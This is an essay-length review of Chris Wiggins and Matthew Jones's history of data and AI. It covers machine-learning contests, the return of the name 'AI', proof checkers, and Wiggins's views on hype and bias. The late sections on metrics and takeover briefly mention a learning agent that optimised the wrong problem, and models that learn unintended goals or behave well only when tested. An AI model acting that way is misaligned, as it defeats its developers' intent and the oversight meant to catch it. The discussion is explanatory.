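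The 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition made neural networks famous. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a network with many layers that they trained on graphics processors, which were a cheap way to do many calculations at once. The runner-up also learned from the labelled photographs, but it used measurements of edges and textures that people had designed, whereas AlexNet learned what to measure. The result therefore shows one kind of machine learning beating another, and offers little evidence about symbolic AI, which by then was hardly competing in image recognition.

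All three contests rewarded correct predictions on new examples and gave no credit for a model that people could understand. An expert system's ability to print the rules behind its answer would have earned it no points.

### Haigh and Jones on the cause

Haigh and Jones both find that data-driven methods developed largely outside the main AI laboratories, in engineering departments and companies, and that the dominant AI research of the 1960s to 1980s made little use of statistics. They disagree about what made the shift from rule-based AI to machine learning possible.

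Haigh puts more weight on the failure of expert systems, cheaper computing and larger datasets. He also describes a change within AI that is easy to miss in Wiggins and Jones's story of outsiders. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Human experts still specified how the beliefs were related, so these networks combined written knowledge with statistics. By 1995 probability had a central place in the standard AI textbook.

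Jones puts more weight on a change in values. In 2001, Breiman described two cultures of statistical modelling. In one, researchers assume a particular random process produced their data and try to describe it. In the other, they treat the process as unknown and look for whatever predicts best. Jones argues that blends like the Netflix winner made people comfortable with accurate models that nobody could interpret, and that the return of neural networks "rests squarely on the legitimation of such ensemble models".

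That is probably too strong. Banks were using neural networks to read cheques years before the Netflix Prize, so opaque models were already acceptable for some jobs where users could measure errors. Haigh also recounts a 2009 project at Microsoft in which Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech recognition system the company had worked on for more than a decade. That result would have attracted attention whatever people thought about interpretability. Jones's explanation works better for the spread of these models into areas such as medicine and lending, where people had expected reasons for a decision.

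Jones has also argued against looking for a single cause or starting point. *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Ali, Dick and others, rejects the idea that AI began at Dartmouth or with Turing's 1950 paper, and places AI within longer histories that include industrial management and colonial rule. By the same reasoning, Bletchley can't be the single origin either.

### Taking back the name

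For years, most people who worked on neural networks did not want to call their work AI, because the term reminded them of failed expert systems. They also had their own conferences. When the organiser of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help run it in 2011, few were interested.

Wiggins dates the rebranding of deep learning as "AI" to about 2015. The names of organisations suggest a gradual change around that date: Facebook opened an "AI Research" laboratory in 2013, OpenAI launched in December 2015, and Google renamed its research division Google AI in 2018. Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), places the full revival of the name in the 2020s.

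He finds it odd that an industry fond of new names went back to "artificial intelligence", and thinks popular culture explains it. "Machine learning" sounds technical, but most people have seen artificial intelligence in films. The older name also suited company founders who told investors and the public that they were building machines as capable as people. This fits Wiggins's view that power and funding influence which terms people use, but the evidence is weaker than it is for McCarthy's choice of name in 1955. Haigh's chart of how often books use each term shows when the language changed, but not why companies changed it.

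### Rules in the systems of 2026

Some critics think symbolic AI has returned under another name. In the World Science Festival conversation *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that most recent progress has come from the "harness", the ordinary code and tools that developers put around a language model. He says this harness is "really symbolic AI". It might run a Python program that the model has written, return the result and let the model try again.

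Marcus counts loops and conditionals as classical AI. Taken literally, this makes the category too broad, because nearly all software contains them, including a spam filter that learns by counting words. Proof checkers are a better example of classical AI. One of them, Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic, so it belongs to the same tradition as the Logic Theorist. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its solutions in Lean, which verified them.

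This is compatible with Wiggins and Jones's thesis, because the central model is still learned. Nobody wrote rules telling AlphaProof which proof to attempt. Lean can verify that a finished proof is correct, but it would not have found these proofs by itself. Language models now also write explicit code, which reduces the hand-coding that once held rule-based AI back, without a return to hand-built expert systems. The rules still matter, because without a checker mathematicians would have to read a long proof line by line before they could trust it.

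Newer training methods are a more serious problem for the thesis, at least where it stresses collected data. A developer can have a model produce many answers to a problem and use a proof checker or software tests to mark each one. Training then makes answers like those that passed more likely. The examples come from the model's own attempts, and people don't have to label them. Large language models still first learn from vast amounts of human writing, so collected data remains essential, but it accounts for less of what they can do than it did when the book came out in 2023.

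This kind of training is closer to the rewards and punishments in Turing's 1948 report than to the mass processing of intercepted messages. It also has a traceable connection to Bletchley. When Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton were developing modern reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from rewards, they and a colleague published a 1983 paper comparing their method with Boxes on Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing problem.

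## What does Wiggins say about AI hype, and how have his judgements held up?

Wiggins builds AI systems for a living and encourages people to use them. At CNN he leads the engineers and data scientists who use AI to sell advertising and subscriptions, personalise what users see and support editors. Columbia Engineering reports that he and colleagues at Edinburgh will co-lead a research project on the sociology and economics of AI. His criticism of AI hype is mostly about how people form their expectations.

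Wiggins was the speaker at a public event on hype at Columbia on 4 February 2026. According to the Center for Science and Society's *Mapping AI* (2026), the event was a primer on what AI is and whether it is sentient, and the organisers invited the audience to start mapping where people used AI on campus. He had already explained much of his thinking in the interview he recorded with Alation in early October 2024.

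### "More is more"

Sangani, the interviewer, asked what had changed since the 1950s. Wiggins gave some credit to better model designs, but much more to labour, data, computing power and money. That week investors had put about $6 billion into a company at a valuation of $157 billion, figures that match OpenAI's funding round. He also credited a change in social norms that people often overlook. People became willing to put their writing and photographs online, where developers could collect them. He found it "kind of humbling" that so much of the progress came from simply having more resources.

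Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which relate the data and computing power used in training to a model's error in predicting text. Suppose each doubling of computing power cuts the error by 5%. Ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much computing power, would cut it by about 40%. This progress is fairly predictable but very expensive, which is why Wiggins puts so much weight on money. But researchers can't tell from a lower average error which tasks the model will be able to do.

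His explanation has held up fairly well. Training a model on its own checked attempts takes a lot of computing power, as he would expect, but researchers also had to work out how to do it.

### Jagged ability

Wiggins called AI "quite jagged". A computer does some things much better than people expect and others much worse, and the boundary keeps moving. He thinks this explains why people have swung between elation and despair about computers for decades.

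One of Wiggins's examples is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 and later the books *What Computers Can't Do* and *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The titles support Wiggins's point that the frustration is old. But Dreyfus was mainly attacking programs built from rules, and Wiggins's own history describes how learned models overtook those programs, so Dreyfus's work is better evidence of how people react to AI than of what a language model can't do.

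Wiggins's other example is ELIZA, whose builder, Joseph Weizenbaum, was surprised and rather disappointed by how much people enjoyed talking to it. Wiggins concludes that surprise depends on people's expectations as well as on the machine. Someone who expects a computer to print an error message may be very impressed by a reply in ordinary English, even if a few text patterns produced it. Once a computer can do something, people often decide the task was trivial and no longer count it as AI, which is one reason he calls the term a moving target.

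Wiggins was still making the point about uneven ability in June 2026, when he told Columbia College that AI tools save a great deal of time on problems people have solved and documented many times, such as writing code. But his students soon learn that a tool that is good at one task may be bad at another they expected it to handle.

That experience supports him, but "jagged" fits any system with uneven results. Wiggins didn't say which tasks would remain hard, so his remark gave people little help in predicting what AI could do two years later.

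### The singularity

Sangani also asked when the singularity would come, by which he meant a completely autonomous, all-knowing AI. Wiggins said he was "not bullish on the singularity arriving anytime soon", but he declined to make any particular bet. No such AI had arrived by late 2026, but this only weakly supports his judgement because he gave no date or probability.

Progress since then has been very fast, but his answer didn't imply that it would be slow. A computer can get much better at many kinds of work without becoming all-knowing, and he said that the boundary of what it can do keeps moving.

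### Rational exuberance

Wiggins often explains hype with the hype cycle, a popular model of how people respond to new technology. Expectations first rise too high, because some people are selling the technology and others are hopeful. They then fall too low when it can't do everything people had imagined. Eventually people reach what he calls "rational exuberance", or enthusiasm for good reasons. He told Alation that companies had reached this point with data science. In the High Signal episode, also from 2024, he said he hoped people would get there with generative AI by using the tools fearlessly and learning where they fail.

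He admitted there that this is difficult when the tools keep changing. The hype cycle works best for a technology that stays roughly the same while opinions of it rise and fall. When the technology improves quickly, someone who tested a model last year and was disappointed may now be as wrong as the enthusiasts were then. Rational exuberance about AI therefore requires people to keep testing it. Wiggins similarly tells students to watch the jagged edge closely.

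He also thinks expectations about AI can have real effects even when they are wrong. A company may stop hiring software engineers because its managers don't know what AI will do and are afraid of making a bad investment. If enough investors avoid an industry for the same reason, it may shrink before any computer can do its work. Employment figures are therefore a poor measure of what AI can do, since hiring may fall because managers are uncertain rather than because AI can do the job. Wiggins has also seen a more welcome effect of the excitement. Colleagues who would never have asked about data now ask how AI could help them, though sometimes a histogram would help them most.

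In June 2026, Wiggins told Columbia College that his main worry about students was that people learn by struggling with ideas, and the makers of many AI tools promise to remove that struggle. The purpose of an essay assignment is for the writing to change the student, but a student may think it is to produce an essay. His worry applies even if AI is reliable, because a better model produces a better essay and may leave the student having learned just as little. He therefore wants instructors to design assignments that don't reward skipping the work.

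### Numbers and objectivity

Wiggins disputes the idea that an AI system is objective because it runs on data. He told Alation that people have long treated anything expressed in numbers as objective, and that they confuse the certainty of "one plus one equals two" with the certainty of a product that happens to use arithmetic.

Sangani had suggested that developers remove much of the human bias when they feed raw text into a model without choosing which features matter. Wiggins replied that people still make subjective choices at other stages. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers. Developers commonly use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

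Wiggins calls it "illusory" to present a chatbot trained on people's comparisons of answers as free of subjective choices. Suppose a user describes a headache, and one answer names the most likely cause while another tells the user to see a doctor. The rules for the people comparing the answers might favour directness or caution, and training will push the chatbot towards whichever the rules favour in conversations with millions of other people.

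This argument doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, so the rapid progress since 2024 has not weakened it. It applies less strongly where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, but even there somebody chooses which problems the model will practise on.

### Choosing a metric, and the question of takeover

While discussing organisations in the High Signal episode, Wiggins said that a single measure of success can help a group work together if the group chooses it wisely. In passing, he compared this choice to what people in Silicon Valley call the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend). At The New York Times, for instance, a team trying to sell more subscriptions might also track how much people read, so that it doesn't gain one at the expense of the other.

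Another story he told in that episode illustrates the problem better, though he told it to explain why students should read their code. Some of his students had built a version of their favourite card game and used existing reinforcement learning software to find a good strategy. The software worked, but when the class looked closely, they found it was solving a different problem.

Choosing a good metric is only part of alignment. A model may also learn a goal that differs from its developers' metric, or behave well only when it appears that someone is testing it. Wiggins's remark doesn't address either possibility.

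Wiggins briefly addressed AI takeover in Future Hindsight's *People Power and AI* (2023), recorded soon after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about his fears. He thought AI was unlikely to dominate humans "in our lifetime", because humans create, deploy and maintain it. He said automated decision systems were already causing real problems, few of which affected chief executives or famous scientists. Jones added that people could confuse these harms with the end of humanity and spend their time on the wrong subject.

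This was a short reply in an interview, far from a developed view on takeover or extinction. His reason is also weak, because people can build a system and still fail to control it, as his students found with their card game. It becomes weaker if models take on more of the programming that goes into building AI, because people will then do less of the creating and maintaining that his answer depended on. His point about present harms doesn't need this argument, since those harms are worth fixing whether or not takeover is likely.

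### Corporate, state and people power

Wiggins's concerns about present harms are mostly about companies. In the Future Hindsight interview, he described how advertising firms use algorithms to choose content that keeps people clicking. They also want detailed data about those people, partly to convince marketers that the advertising works. In 2026 he told Columbia College that AI had worsened a problem about 20 years old, in which a very well-funded industry makes money by interrupting people's attention. He has inside knowledge of that industry because his job at CNN includes increasing advertising revenue.

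Wiggins and Jones describe the politics of data as an unstable game between corporate power, state power and people power. They want a balance among the three that would make data "compatible with democracy". Their proposals include new regulation, stronger antitrust enforcement and activism by technology workers. They also suggest using rivalries between companies to serve the public, as when one firm has a commercial reason to oppose another's use of data.

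People power also includes social norms, such as whether the public accepts constant tracking in return for convenience. Wiggins points out that when The New York Times began charging online readers in 2011, many clever people called the idea ridiculous. Readers were willing to pay, which gave the newspaper an alternative to advertising. But money also gives companies influence. The funding round that Wiggins mentioned in 2024 valued one AI developer at $157 billion.

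A 1974 privacy bill is the best evidence for Wiggins and Jones's claim that things could have gone differently. Senator Sam Ervin proposed giving Americans control over their personal data in government and corporate databases. The bill had support from both parties, but businesses opposed it, and one credit card company warned that it would raise costs for industry and consumers. Congress narrowed the bill, and the resulting Privacy Act covered only the federal government. After that, Wiggins and Jones write, the free use of personal data came to seem "a natural state of affairs". Jones says such decisions show that "it ain't necessarily so", which is why historians study them.

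Tarnoff accepts that people made choices but calls this "only half the truth", because powerful interests limited what they could choose. He thinks the book pays too little attention to capitalism, colonialism and American military power, and that readers may therefore underestimate how hard change will be. If those forces are the cause, he argues, rebalancing power within the present system won't be enough. He looks instead to efforts such as democratically run community broadband networks and truck drivers smashing their employers' monitoring devices with mallets.

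Tarnoff also complains that the book links the history of statistics too loosely to the history of computing. Galton developed some of his methods in the service of racial hierarchy, and companies and governments now use methods derived from them in automated systems that can reinforce such hierarchies. Tarnoff wanted the book to explain more fully how one led to the other. This is a serious gap in a book about the origins of AI, because a shared mathematical technique doesn't by itself explain why a modern system treats people unfairly. The system's data, its purpose and the people in charge of it may matter more.

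The fate of Ervin's bill supports both sides of the argument about choice. Congress considered a real alternative, so later data practices were not inevitable. But the companies that profited from personal data were strong enough to win an exemption, and a new attempt to balance the three powers would have to overcome much richer companies.
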